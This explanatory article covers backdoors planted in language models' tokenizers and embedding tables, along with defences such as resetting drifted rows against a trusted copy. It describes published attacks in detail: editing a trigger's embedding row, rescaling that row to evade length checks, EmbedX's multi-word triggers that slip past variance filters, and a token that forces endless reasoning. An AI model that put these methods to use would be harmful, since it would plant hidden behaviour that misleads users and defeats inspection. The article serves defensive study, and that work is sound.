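# Cleaning the embedding layer of language models against token-mapping backdoors

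## How a word becomes a vector, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or other feature, called the trigger. Attackers can plant backdoors in several parts of a model, including the first step, where software turns each piece of text into a number and uses that number to look up a list of learned values in a large table. If an attacker corrupts the link between a word and its number, or between the number and its values, the rest of the network receives the wrong input whenever that word appears, even if the rest of the network is intact. The literature has no settled name for this kind of corruption, so "token-mapping backdoor" is a descriptive label. Cleaning the table, or embedding-layer sanitisation, means finding the suspect links or values and resetting, replacing or dropping them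 before later layers use them.

### From text to vectors

A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are the words, word fragments and symbols that the model handles as single units, and gives each token its numeric ID. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* uses the example sentence "deny all unauthorized users". For this sentence, the tokenizer of BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018, returns the IDs 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198 and 102. The first and last mark the start and end of the text, and the others stand for the four words in order, so 9772 is "deny".

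BERT's splitting scheme, WordPiece, keeps frequent words whole and breaks infrequent ones into several tokens. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless", which becomes "loss" and "##less". A trigger word can therefore be one token or several, and if it is several, it shares those tokens with other words.

When a model generates text, the tokenizer also turns output IDs back into words. It is usually stored as a plain-text file, separate from the model's weights, so anyone with write access can tamper with it in a text editor.

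The IDs carry no meaning in themselves. The model uses each one as a row number in the embedding table, a matrix *E* with one row of learned numbers for every token. If the vocabulary holds |V| tokens and each row is *d* numbers long, *E* has |V| rows and *d* columns. The row that belongs to one token is its token vector. The textbook chapter *Transformers* writes the lookup as a multiplication. Represent the token as a "one-hot" vector *x* with |V| entries, all zero except for a 1 at the position of the token's ID. Then the token vector *v* is

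$$v = xE$$

In practice software can skip the multiplication and read the row directly, with the same result. A toy table of five tokens and three dimensions makes it concrete:

| ID | Token | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | all | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | deny | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | unauthorized | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | users | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

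Here "deny" has the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the table selects row 2, which is (0.9, −0.4, 0.1). The whole sentence has the IDs 2, 1, 3, 4 and becomes a stack of four rows. If someone overwrites row 2, the network receives a different vector for "deny" in every sentence that contains the word, while "allow all users" (0, 1, 4) produces the same numbers as before.

A word's row is the same wherever the word appears in the sentence, so the model needs another way to represent word order. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) adds together each token's vector, a vector for its position, and a vector for which of two text segments it belongs to. (Many other models bring in position later, inside the layers.) For the example sentence, the result is a matrix with six rows, one per token, and 768 columns, which the first transformer layer takes as input.

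Inside that layer, a step called attention multiplies each row by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the queries with the keys and uses the resulting scores to mix the values across positions. Only attention moves information between positions in the layer. A BERT classifier bases its prediction on the final vector at the opening marker, so a backdoor that gives "deny" an abnormal vector can change the prediction only if attention carries that vector's effect to the marker.

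### How large the table is

BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each, according to Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation. (Devlin and colleagues round the vocabulary to 30,000.) The table therefore holds 30,522 × 768 = 23,440,896 numbers, about 21% of the model's roughly 110 million parameters. *Compressing Large-Scale Transformer-Based Models* (2020) reports the same share. A single row has 768 numbers, or roughly seven of every million parameters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* that one such row can carry a backdoor.

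The embedding table's share of a model's parameters falls as models grow, because the other layers grow faster. In BERT-large the table has about 31 million parameters, nearly 10% of the model according to *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022). *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each needs 537 million parameters. That would be just under 7% of a model with 8 billion parameters. A defender who inspects only the table of such a model therefore checks a smaller fraction of the parameters that could hold a backdoor, but has over four times as many rows to check as in BERT.

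### Models that use the table twice

A model that writes text needs a second table at the far end, to turn the last layer's vector into a choice of token. Press and Wolf's *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) recommended one shared table for both jobs, an arrangement known as weight tying. If *h* is the last layer's vector, the scores for all tokens are

$$u = hE^{\top}$$

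which means that the score of each token is the dot product of *h* with that token's row. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

In the toy table, suppose *h* is (1, 0, 2). The word "users" gets the highest score, 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, while "deny" scores 1.1 and gets a probability of 24%. Changing the third number in the "deny" row from 0.1 to 2.1 raises its score to 5.1 and its probability to 94%, even if the prompt doesn't contain the word. An attacker's edit to a tied model can therefore affect ordinary output, where somebody might notice it. A defender who resets a row also changes how likely the model is to write the token, as well as how it represents the token as input.

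BERT ties its tables by default, but a BERT sentiment classifier avoids the problem because it never computes scores over the vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues instead put a small new layer on top of the network, with one set of weights per class. Among text generators, whether the tables are tied varies with model size. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Qwen3 models tie their tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upwards.

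Tying also affects what a normal row looks like. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, about 70% of the early training signal to the shared table came from the output side. After 10,000 training steps, row lengths (the Euclidean norm of each vector) still clustered around 0.8 to 1.0 in the untied input table, but varied with how often each token occurs in text in the tied table. This is only one training run per design, at an early stage, but it suggests that a defender looking for rows of unusual length cannot use the same threshold for both designs.

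### Measuring a backdoor and a defence

Yang and colleagues formalise the attacker's aim for a text classifier as two requirements. The model should output a class the attacker has picked, called the target class, when the input contains the trigger, and it should perform as it did before when the trigger is absent. Each requirement has its own measure.

The attack success rate covers the first:

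$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{non-target inputs classified as the target once the trigger is in}}{\text{all non-target inputs}}$$

The formula leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class, because their correct answer is also the one the attacker wants. For models that write free text, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts the triggered inputs that yield the attacker's chosen output. If the backdoor is meant to disable refusals, any harmful request that the model does not refuse counts as a success.

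Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, covers the second demand. It is the share of correct answers on inputs without a trigger.

Detectors need a separate measure, the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items they flag as suspect. These items may be tokens, incoming prompts or whole models, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Suppose an attacker wants a film-review classifier to label any review containing a trigger as "positive", and we test the backdoored model on 1,000 reviews, half of them negative. Without the trigger, it classifies 920 reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. With the trigger added to the 500 negative reviews, it labels 490 of them positive, an attack success rate of 98%. A scan of BERT's embedding table then flags the trigger token and 61 of the other 30,521 tokens. The false alarm rate is only 0.2%, but the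 defender still has to find the one real trigger among 62 flagged tokens. The same rate on a vocabulary of 130,000 would produce about 260 false alarms.

A successful repair generally can't bring the attack success rate to zero, because even a classifier without a backdoor mistakenly assigns some inputs to the target class. Yang and colleagues measured this floor on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. A clean BERT with 92.55% accuracy still had an attack success rate of 8.96%. A defence that reduces the rate to 9% in a backdoored version of that model has done about all it can.

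Clean accuracy does not help find a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this on adapters, small sets of add-on weights that users download to specialise a model. With 23 or more poisoned training examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Even with 50, the backdoored adapter and a clean one showed no statistically significant difference on an ordinary test set. The attack success rate would reveal the backdoor, and researchers can measure it because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a defender with a suspicious download doesn't know the trigger needed to measure it.

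### Who the attacker is, and what the defender holds

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers who control the model from attackers who control training data. The clearest case of model control is an attacker who publishes model files. They can change any of the weights, including a single row of the embedding table, and test the result before release. Yang and colleagues consider this situation because developers routinely build on models released by third parties.

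A supplier of training data has less direct power because they can only add or alter examples. The victim's own training run then writes the backdoor into the weights, usually changing many of them. The poisoned share of the data varies widely between experiments. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests shares from 1% to 30%. Some experiments also let the attacker falsify the labels, while in "clean-label" attacks the labels must be correct.

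Either kind of attacker may be adaptive, meaning that they know which defence will be used and design the backdoor to evade it. NIST notes that researchers have often published defences against attacks that alter inputs at run time after testing them on weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. There is no obvious reason why backdoor defences would be different, so a result against an adaptive attacker is better evidence that a defence works than a result against a standard attack.

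What a defender can do depends on what is at hand:

- The suspect weights. Anyone who downloads an open model has these, and can read, edit or retrain every row of the table.
- A trusted copy, meaning a checkpoint that the defender believes is clean, usually the original pre-trained model. It allows a row-by-row comparison, provided that both models use the same tokenizer and the same row length. If the suspect publisher trained the model from scratch, there may be no such copy.
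- Clean data: inputs free of the trigger, with correct labels where the task needs them. These serve to retrain a model and to check that a repair has not damaged it.
- The poisoned training data. A firm that trained its own model on bought or scraped text may still have the files, and the trigger is somewhere in them.
- Only the running model. The customer of a hosted service can send inputs and look at outputs but has no table to inspect or repair.

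Defenders have different combinations of these resources. A developer who downloads a finished BERT classifier has the suspect weights and can probably download Google's original model as a trusted copy, but will rarely see the training data. A customer of a hosted service may have only access to the running model and some clean examples of their own.

One test is possible even with that last combination. Yang and colleagues suggest inserting each rare word in the vocabulary, one at a time, into a small set of clean sentences and comparing the accuracy for each word. A trigger should stand out because it pushes all the sentences into one class. Running all 30,522 BERT tokens through 100 sentences takes about 3 million classifications, which is manageable for a model of that size. But if the trigger is two words that must occur together, there are about 466 million pairs to test.

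## What a token-mapping backdoor changes

Inserting words one at a time can reveal a trigger, but it doesn't show which part of the model makes the trigger work. Suppose two classifiers label every review containing "mn" as positive. In the first, somebody overwrote the embedding row for "mn", while in the second, the row is the original and the later layers have learned to react to it. Resetting the row repairs only the first classifier.

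### The definition and its forms

A model with tokenizer *T*, embedding table *E* and remaining layers *g* computes

$$\text{output} = g(E(T(\text{text})))$$

A token-mapping backdoor is one whose trigger stops working when a defender restores the trigger's original IDs and rows but leaves *g* as it is in the suspect model. The attacker may have altered *g* too, as long as the trigger can't set off the hidden behaviour without the corrupted link. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call a similar group "embedding-layer backdoors". That name doesn't fit a tampered tokenizer, which leaves the embedding layer unchanged.

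One form of the backdoor corrupts the link from text to ID. In the toy table of five tokens, the tokenizer might give "deny" the ID 0, which belongs to "allow". The sentence "deny all unauthorized users" then becomes 0, 1, 3, 4, exactly as if the user had typed "allow". Every weight is intact, so a scan of the table finds nothing. The attacker can only use vectors already in the table, so the word can only behave like some other existing token.

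An attacker who corrupts the link from ID to vector has more freedom, because they can set row 2 to a vector that no real word has. They can also move the rows of several words towards a single point, so that any of those words triggers the same behaviour.

| Corrupted link | What differs from a trusted copy | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text to ID | The tokenizer file | The table and all other weights |
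| ID to vector | The trigger's row or rows | The tokenizer and the other rows, often the later layers too |
| Several IDs to nearly the same vector | The rows of several words, and the later layers if the attacker trained them to respond | The tokenizer and most rows |
| None: the trigger is a word, but the mechanism is in the later layers | The later layers | The tokenizer, and every row if training froze the table |

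*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives clear examples of the last kind. Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities, and to agree with the user's wrong suggestion whenever an ordinary phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. Khilar froze the embedding table during training, so its vectors stayed identical to the base model's and only the layers that process them changed. The working backdoors still succeeded on close to 100% of triggered prompts.

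Many backdoors depend on both the embedding table and the later layers. When a victim trains all of a model's weights on poisoned data, the trigger's embedding row and the later layers change together, and it isn't obvious in advance how much each contributes. If restoring the row cut the attack success rate from 98% to 50%, say, the backdoor would be only partly a token-mapping backdoor, and cleaning the table would leave the rest of it in place.

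### Replacing and editing rows in BERT

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a pre-trained BERT that victims then train further on their own data. They chose five rare letter strings as triggers, including "cf" and "mn", and replaced their embedding rows with the average of the rows for ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive sentiment. They then retrained the whole model so that the triggers would keep working after the victim's training.

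Rare strings suit this purpose because their tokens hardly ever occur in the data, so training on a classification task barely changes the embedding rows the attacker set for them.

When the attacker knew the victim's dataset, the attack flipped 100% of negative film reviews to positive and 100% of toxic posts to non-toxic. It flipped only 57.8% of spam emails. Kurita and colleagues suspect the trigger was less effective on spam because those emails contain such strong signals of being spam. On film reviews without the trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a model without the backdoor.

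A further experiment tested the two ingredients separately, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches in the victim's training. These settings made the backdoor harder to preserve:

| What the attacker did | Negative reviews flipped to positive |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean model) | 6% |
| Replaced the rows only | 30–39% |
| Retrained the model only | 10–51% |
| Replaced the rows, then retrained | 50–63% |

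The ranges cover attackers who knew the victim's dataset and attackers who had to use other reviews. Replacing the rows clearly helped, but we can't tell from the experiment how closely this attack fits the definition, because the retraining also updated the trigger rows and Kurita and colleagues did not put the original rows back to see what remained. An inspector would find rare strings whose rows had moved towards those of positive words, along with changes throughout the rest of the model.

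Yang and colleagues dropped the retraining. They changed only the trigger's row in a BERT classifier's embedding layer, adjusting it by gradient descent until the model assigned sentences containing the trigger to the target class. With the task's own training data, the attack success rate was between 99.2% and 100% on five tasks, three in sentiment analysis and two that involved judging pairs of sentences. On a sixth task, with five sentiment classes, they planted five triggers in one model, each for a different class, and all had success rates close to 100%.

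They also needed no data from the task. When they trained the row on general text from Wikipedia, the attack still succeeded at least 98.6% of the time on the first five tasks. Retraining the whole model on the same kind of text cut clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.55% to 62.39%, while editing one row left it unchanged. Editing the row lowered accuracy on three of the other tasks by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points, presumably because a few of the test texts contained the trigger.

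The backdoor was least successful when its training texts were much shorter than the texts it was tested on. An embedding row trained on SST-2, whose training texts average ten words, succeeded on only 73% of Amazon reviews, which average nearly 80. Longer training texts fixed this. The backdoor also survived further training by the victim, with success rates of at least 98% on both sets of reviews that Yang and colleagues tested.

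After every training step, they scaled the row back to its original length. This defeats a check for unusually long rows, but not a comparison with the original. In the toy table, the row for "deny" is (0.9, −0.4, 0.1), with a length of 0.99. Suppose an attacker replaces it with (0.1, 0.9, −0.4). The length is still 0.99 because the row contains the same three numbers in a different order. The drift, which is the distance between the old row and the new one, is

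$$\sqrt{(-0.8)^2 + 1.3^2 + (-0.5)^2} \approx 1.61$$

If the attacker edited a finished classifier this way, an inspector with a trusted copy of the unedited classifier would see a large drift in one row and none in the other 30,521. If the victim has trained the model since, or if the only trusted copy is Google's original BERT, ordinary training will have moved many other rows too.

### The same edit in larger models

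Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TrojFM*, applied the idea to text generators with 8 billion parameters or more: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-70B and Mistral's 8×22B model. They trained only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens. The triggers were words such as "literally" and "invariably" rather than odd letter strings, and a language model worked them into each sentence without changing its meaning.

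The attacker in this case doesn't know what the victim will use the model for, so there is no target class. Training instead pulled the network's final vectors for all triggered inputs towards each other and pushed them away from the vectors for the same inputs without the trigger. If the vectors for triggered inputs are nearly alike, the model should give nearly the same response to every triggered prompt.

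Nie and colleagues counted an attack on a classification task as successful when a triggered input fell into the most common class. By that measure, their attack succeeded on 86% to 94% of triggered inputs in SST-2 and 80% to 98% in a set of news articles. These figures aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' results. In a two-class task, the most common class always holds at least half of the inputs, so the score can't fall below 50%, far above the floor of about 9% for a clean BERT. For question answering, Nie and colleagues measured the similarity between the answers to different triggered questions, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means the same direction in vector space. The answers converged somewhat but were far from a single fixed answer.

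The published percentages for how much of a model the attack changes are inconsistent. Khilar cites 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ percent for Llama-3-8B, as printed in the original paper, but this can't be right if the attack changes a whole row. One row of 4,096 numbers is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ percent of 8 billion parameters, while the printed share corresponds to fewer than 1,600 numbers. The Llama-2-70B figure, 2.37 × 10⁻⁵ percent, does match two full rows of 8,192 numbers. The Mistral figure, 9.39 × 10⁻⁴ percent, contradicts the paper's statement that the attack updates less than 10⁻⁴ percent. The description of the method, in which only the trigger's rows change, is a better guide for an inspector than these percentages.

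Accuracy on untriggered inputs fell by at most 0.6 percentage points in the two classification tasks. But when Nie and colleagues had Llama-3-70B predict the next token of Wikipedia text, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 61.3%. Because Llama 3 uses separate input and output embedding tables, editing a few input rows can only affect text that contains those tokens. Either the tokens were common in the test text or something else about the model changed, perhaps the precision at which the software stored its weights. An inspector might therefore find more differences than a few edited rows.

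The backdoor largely survived four defences, including further training on clean data and rephrasing the prompt. None involved comparing the embedding table with the original model's, which is the check most likely to expose an attack of this design.

One row can also control how long a model runs. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked four reasoning models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They learned a vector that made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each finished sentence, and wrote it into the row for the token "!!!!!". With that token in the prompt, all four models kept reasoning until they hit the 4,000-token limit on every question in three sets of mathematics problems. Without the attack, the models averaged 525 to 1,631 tokens per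 question and reached the limit at most 14% of the time. The attack wastes computing time, so a defender who checks only for wrong or harmful answers could miss it.

Clean accuracy rose in some tests and fell by as much as 10 percentage points in others, although an unused row shouldn't affect the answers at all. Random variation is the most likely explanation, since each test had only 43 to 50 questions and a 10-point drop is about five questions. Zhang and colleagues also report that the backdoor did little damage to normal performance in a larger check, with 500 questions from each of six benchmarks.

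Before editing the embedding table, the researchers tried to get the same effect with ordinary text by replacing the learned vector with the closest real token's vector, but the attack stopped working. It also failed when they added random noise during training to make the vector more tolerant of changes, and when they repeatedly moved it to the nearest real token during training. These failures suggest that the vector was too far from any real token for a user to reproduce it by typing, so an attacker would have to write it into the table. This is encouraging for defenders because restoring the original row should remove it.

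In the noise experiment, training still converged when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, about ten times the spread of ordinary values in the table. A vector trained that way could probably withstand small random changes to its row, so a defender should replace a suspect row completely rather than just add noise to it.

### EmbedX: many words, one vector

In all these attacks, each trigger has its own row, which the attacker has to train to produce the hidden behaviour. In *EmbedX*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated training the behaviour from choosing the trigger words. They first learned a single vector, called a soft trigger, that pushed the model towards a chosen output. They then trained the later layers to produce that output whenever the vector appeared, while keeping the internal activity for triggered inputs close to that for ordinary ones. Finally, they moved the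 rows of chosen words towards the soft trigger until those words had the same effect.

Adding a new trigger word requires only the last step. Planting the first backdoor took 27 to 103 minutes, depending on the model and dataset, but adding another word took about half a second, compared with 2.5 to 10 minutes to retrain a conventional backdoor. In that comparison, EmbedX had a 100% attack success rate for every word on four classification tasks in all four models (BLOOM-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-9B).

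The trigger words can be common. In a test on LLaMA3-8B, Yan and colleagues used ten such words, including "lorry", "truck", "report", "secret" and "balance", to make the model respond with a malicious link. Each word worked 98% or 99% of the time, and 1% of prompts without a trigger also produced the link. They also used different words for speakers of six languages, which worked at least 96% of the time in the two models tested. Testing every rare word, as Yang and colleagues propose, would miss such triggers unless the defender also tested common words. However, a common trigger may expose the attack, because anyone who types "report" in an innocent prompt will set it off, and someone may complain.

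Yan and colleagues also compared EmbedX with Yang and colleagues' single-vector edit, which succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 99% for EmbedX. They don't name the model or dataset they used for this comparison, so it is hard to know why the older method did so much worse than it had on BERT. The later layers may not have been trained to respond to the edited row. But single-row edits can do better than 72.5% in modern models, since Zhang and colleagues' attack worked every time in models of about the same size.

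Someone inspecting an EmbedX model would find an unchanged tokenizer, several altered embedding rows and altered later layers. The rows might not look strange on their own. Yan and colleagues found that the soft trigger was 0.57 to 0.72 from ordinary tokens in a prompt when they placed no limit on the vector, but only 0.10 to 0.15 when their training penalised large distances. The altered words were 0.10 to 0.18 from the ordinary tokens. A defender who looks for vectors far from all the others would therefore have little evidence of tampering. These distances don't show how far each word had moved from its own original row, which a comparison with a trusted copy would measure.

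EmbedX should still count as a token-mapping backdoor. The later layers learned to respond to the soft trigger rather than to any particular word, so restoring a word's original row should stop that word from setting off the behaviour. The experiments don't test this directly. If so, resetting the rows would disable the known triggers but leave the trained response in the later layers, and an attacker who regained access to the embedding table could connect a new word to that response in half a second. The backdoor also kept most of its success against a filter that flags vectors with unusual variance, and against BEEAR, a method that retrains the model to suppress hidden behaviour.

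### New terms and synonyms

Legitimate changes to a model can look much like these attacks. Suppose a hospital adds the drug name "semaglutide" to BERT's vocabulary as a single token and trains the model on clinical notes. The tokenizer now has a new entry, and the embedding table has a new row with no counterpart in the trusted copy. With no original row to restore, the closest equivalent is to return to the old tokenizer, which would probably split the name into several pieces. The model would then lose much of what it had learned about the drug, so its outputs would change, just as they would if the hospital had removed a trigger.

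The definition still correctly excludes a changed mapping without hidden behaviour, because that isn't a backdoor. But an inspector can't tell from the table whether there is hidden behaviour, so they have to look at how the word affects the output. The effect of a drug name should depend on the sentence: "started semaglutide" and "stopped semaglutide" should lead to different conclusions. Yang and colleagues' triggers push almost every sentence into the same class. In a classifier, inserting the new term into varied sentences would therefore distinguish a legitimate term from a trigger fairly well. This is harder in a text generator, because the defender doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

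Company names are a harder case than drugs. Kurita and colleagues used five technology companies as triggers, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and made the classifier label any review that mentioned one as positive. The attack worked on 100% of negative reviews, and the model's accuracy on clean data was 92%. An investment firm that trains a model on technology news would expect the embedding rows for these names to change even without an attack. If much of the training text came from the companies' own press releases, the model might develop a mild positive bias that nobody planted. An insertion test would expose a name that flips every review, but it couldn't show whether a mild bias was planted or accidental.

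Synonyms can also cause false alarms in a search for words with nearly the same vector. "Lorry" and "truck" mean the same thing, so their rows may be close together in a clean model. They don't meet the definition, because neither row has changed and neither word triggers hidden behaviour. Closeness is more suspicious between words with unrelated meanings, such as "lorry" and "balance", especially if their rows were far apart in the trusted copy.

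Yan and colleagues used both "lorry" and "truck" as triggers, to reach British and American users. A check of distances between pairs of words could easily miss such triggers. Suppose the two words' embedding rows are 0.1 apart in the clean model and an attacker shifts both by 1.0 in the same direction. They are still 0.1 apart, as synonyms should be, so only comparing each row with its original would show that both have moved.

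## Comparing the embedding table with a trusted copy

Ordinary fine-tuning changes many rows of the embedding table, so a changed row alone doesn't prove tampering. In a film-review classifier, the row for "movie" may well have moved further from Google's original than the row for a rare string. Embedding Purification (E-PUR), proposed in *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), allows for this by scoring each row by how far it has moved relative to how common its word is. It then resets the highest-scoring rows to their original values.

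The defense is meant for someone who downloads a fine-tuned BERT classifier from an untrusted source, can also download the official BERT, and has a small set of clean examples, usually 64 sentences. Retraining the classifier on so few sentences is unlikely to repair the trigger's row in the embedding table, because the trigger is a rare string that almost certainly doesn't occur in them. Resetting the whole table to the official BERT's values would repair that row, but it would also erase anything useful that fine-tuning had added to the table.

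### The score and the reset

For each token *i*, the defender subtracts the trusted row from the suspect row to get the difference δ*ᵢ*, whose Euclidean length is the token's drift. They then look up *fᵢ*, the number of times the word occurs in a large body of ordinary text. (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues took these counts from Kurita and colleagues.) The score is

$$s_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2}{\log(\max(f_i, 20))}$$

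The defender ranks all tokens by this score, overwrites the top 200 rows with the trusted values and keeps the rest. For BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, 200 rows are about 0.7% of the table.

The floor of 20 stops very rare words from getting inflated scores. Without it, the score of a word that occurs once would require dividing by zero, the logarithm of 1, and the divisor for a word that occurs twice would be only 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With the floor, every word that occurs 20 times or fewer has the same divisor, 3.00. The formula doesn't specify the logarithm's base, but changing the base multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

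The numbers below are invented, for a film-review classifier with the trigger "mn":

| Token | Count in ordinary text | Drift | Divisor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mn (the trigger) | 20 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| cinematography | 400 | 0.9 | 5.99 | 0.15 |
| movie | 20,000 | 0.6 | 9.90 | 0.06 |
| a rare, harmless word | 2 | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.03 |

Without the floor, the harmless word would score 0.14, more than twice as much as "movie".

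E-PUR always resets 200 rows, even in a clean model. It is therefore a repair method and can't be used to detect whether a model had a backdoor. If the model has a single one-token trigger, at least 199 of the resets are unnecessary, which matters only if they damage the model.

### Why common words drift further

In a BERT classifier, a token's row gets a training signal only from examples that contain the token, so a common word's row receives many more updates than a rare one's. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues modelled these updates as a random walk, using an earlier result that the distance from the starting point grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A word that appears 20,000 times should then drift only about 3.3 times as far as a word that appears 20 times. Dividing the distance by the logarithm of the word's count is meant to cancel this growth.

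The defender can't count the updates because they don't have the attacker's training data. They use word counts from ordinary text instead, assuming that each word's count in the training data is roughly the same multiple *C* of its count in ordinary text. This assumption fails for a trigger, which appears far more often in the poisoned data than in ordinary text. If the attacker also edited the trigger's embedding row directly, as Kurita et al. and Yang et al. did, the edit adds to the drift from training.

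The derivation is loose in one place, because the logarithm of *C* × *f* is log *C* + log *f* but the final score leaves out log *C*. This matters when the training set is much smaller than the text behind the counts. A word with a count of 20 may then never occur in training, so its row hardly changes, but the formula still divides by log 20, which is about 3. The error happens to help the defender because it gives untouched rare words scores close to zero.

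Words that are much more common in the task data than in ordinary text are a bigger problem. In the invented example, nobody tampered with "cinematography", but it scores higher than "movie" because film reviews mention it unusually often. A classifier trained on legal contracts or clinical notes would have many such words. They take up places among the 200, and resetting them removes some of what the model learned about its subject.

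Khilar used a measured baseline instead of word counts, but for a statistic computed from the early transformer layers rather than the embedding table. The defender trains at least five clean models from the same base and records the statistic's mean and standard deviation across them for each token. The defender then calculates how many standard deviations the suspect model's value is above that mean. In tests on three backdoors, this version found a trigger token every time, while the raw statistic never did.

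The same idea could apply to drift in the embedding table, though Khilar kept the table frozen and so couldn't test this. Suppose that "cinematography" drifts by 0.8 on average in clean film-review classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its drift of 0.9 in the suspect model is one standard deviation above that average. If "mn" drifts by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its drift of 2.0 in the suspect is 39 standard deviations above. But this method requires training several classifiers on similar text, and E-PUR is meant for defenders who lack the data or computing power to train even one.

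The link between frequency and drift is also specific to models like BERT classifiers. In a text generator that uses the same embedding table for input and output, each training step adjusts the scores of all tokens, which changes every row. A rare word's row can then move even if the word never appears in the training text, so the logarithm of frequency may be the wrong correction.

### How far the trigger stood out

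On SST-2, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found a score of 0.4353 for the trigger word and less than 0.1 for the other words. Khilar cites these figures as separating trigger words from ordinary ones, but they cover only one trigger word on one dataset. The gap is still large enough to rank that trigger first, well within the top 200.

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.4353 corresponds to a drift of about 1.30 if the word's count is at or below the floor, while a word with a count of 20,000 could drift by as much as 0.99 and still score below 0.1. The raw drifts may therefore have been much closer together than the scores.

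The experiments also used high poisoning rates. In most of the attacks on sentiment classifiers, half the training examples were poisoned. Training ran for 5,000 steps of eight examples, so the trigger appeared about 20,000 times. At a 1% poisoning rate, it would appear 400 times. If drift grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, the trigger's score would fall from 0.44 to about 0.26, still well above the scores of other words. This is an extrapolation from the paper's rule, and nobody seems to have measured scores at low poisoning rates.

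The frequency correction may be unnecessary for a crude edit to a single row. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, ranked a model's individual weights instead of whole rows. They tested the ranking on Yang and colleagues' attack, where the weights the attacker changed are known exactly. Squared drift alone put 95.4% of the trigger row's weights in the top 1% of all the model's weights, and 94.8% in the top 0.1%. Their indicator, which divides squared drift by an estimate of how sharply the loss on clean data curves along each weight, raised these figures to 98.7% and 97.7%.

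### What the reset costs

*Fine-mixing*, by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, says in its appendix that resetting 100 or 200 rows gives similar results, but that resetting more than 1,000 may slightly reduce clean accuracy. This remark is the only direct evidence on clean accuracy, and the paper gives no figures for it.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues' main results give limited evidence about how the reset affects accuracy. Their SST-2 classifiers had accuracies of about 90% to 93% before cleaning and 89% to 90% after, but the cleaning combined E-PUR with Fine-mixing, which mixes suspect and original weights and then retrains the model on clean data. They also kept as many of the suspect weights as they needed to bring accuracy above a chosen threshold, 89% for SST-2. A harmful reset could therefore have led them to keep more suspect weights, rather than lowering the final accuracy.

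Resetting these rows will probably still reduce accuracy only slightly. A reset row affects only inputs that contain its token, and most of the top 200 tokens are probably rare. If each appeared in one review in 10,000, at most 2% of reviews would contain any of them. If the reset then made one in ten predictions on those reviews wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. The loss would be larger in specialised classifiers, where some of the 200 are technical terms that appear in many inputs.

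### If the trusted copy isn't clean, or isn't the right one

E-PUR depends on the official weights being clean. If they already contain the backdoor, the trigger's row is nearly the same in both models, so its drift is small and E-PUR doesn't reset it. Even if the row reaches the top 200, the reset copies the poisoned vector back in.

With Kurita and colleagues' attack, a victim could easily use the attacker's file as the reference by comparing the fine-tuned model with the one they started from. If the attacker built that model from Google's BERT, comparing with Google's own release solves the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also recommend checking a download's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher's model is clean.

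If no clean original exists, the defender needs a different kind of method. *Patronus* (2025) removes backdoors from the pre-trained model itself by searching for triggers, then retraining all the weights to suppress them. In one test, the retraining loss fell from 0.151 to 0.015 within a short run. Anyone who can fine-tune the model should be able to do this, but that again excludes the defenders E-PUR is meant for.

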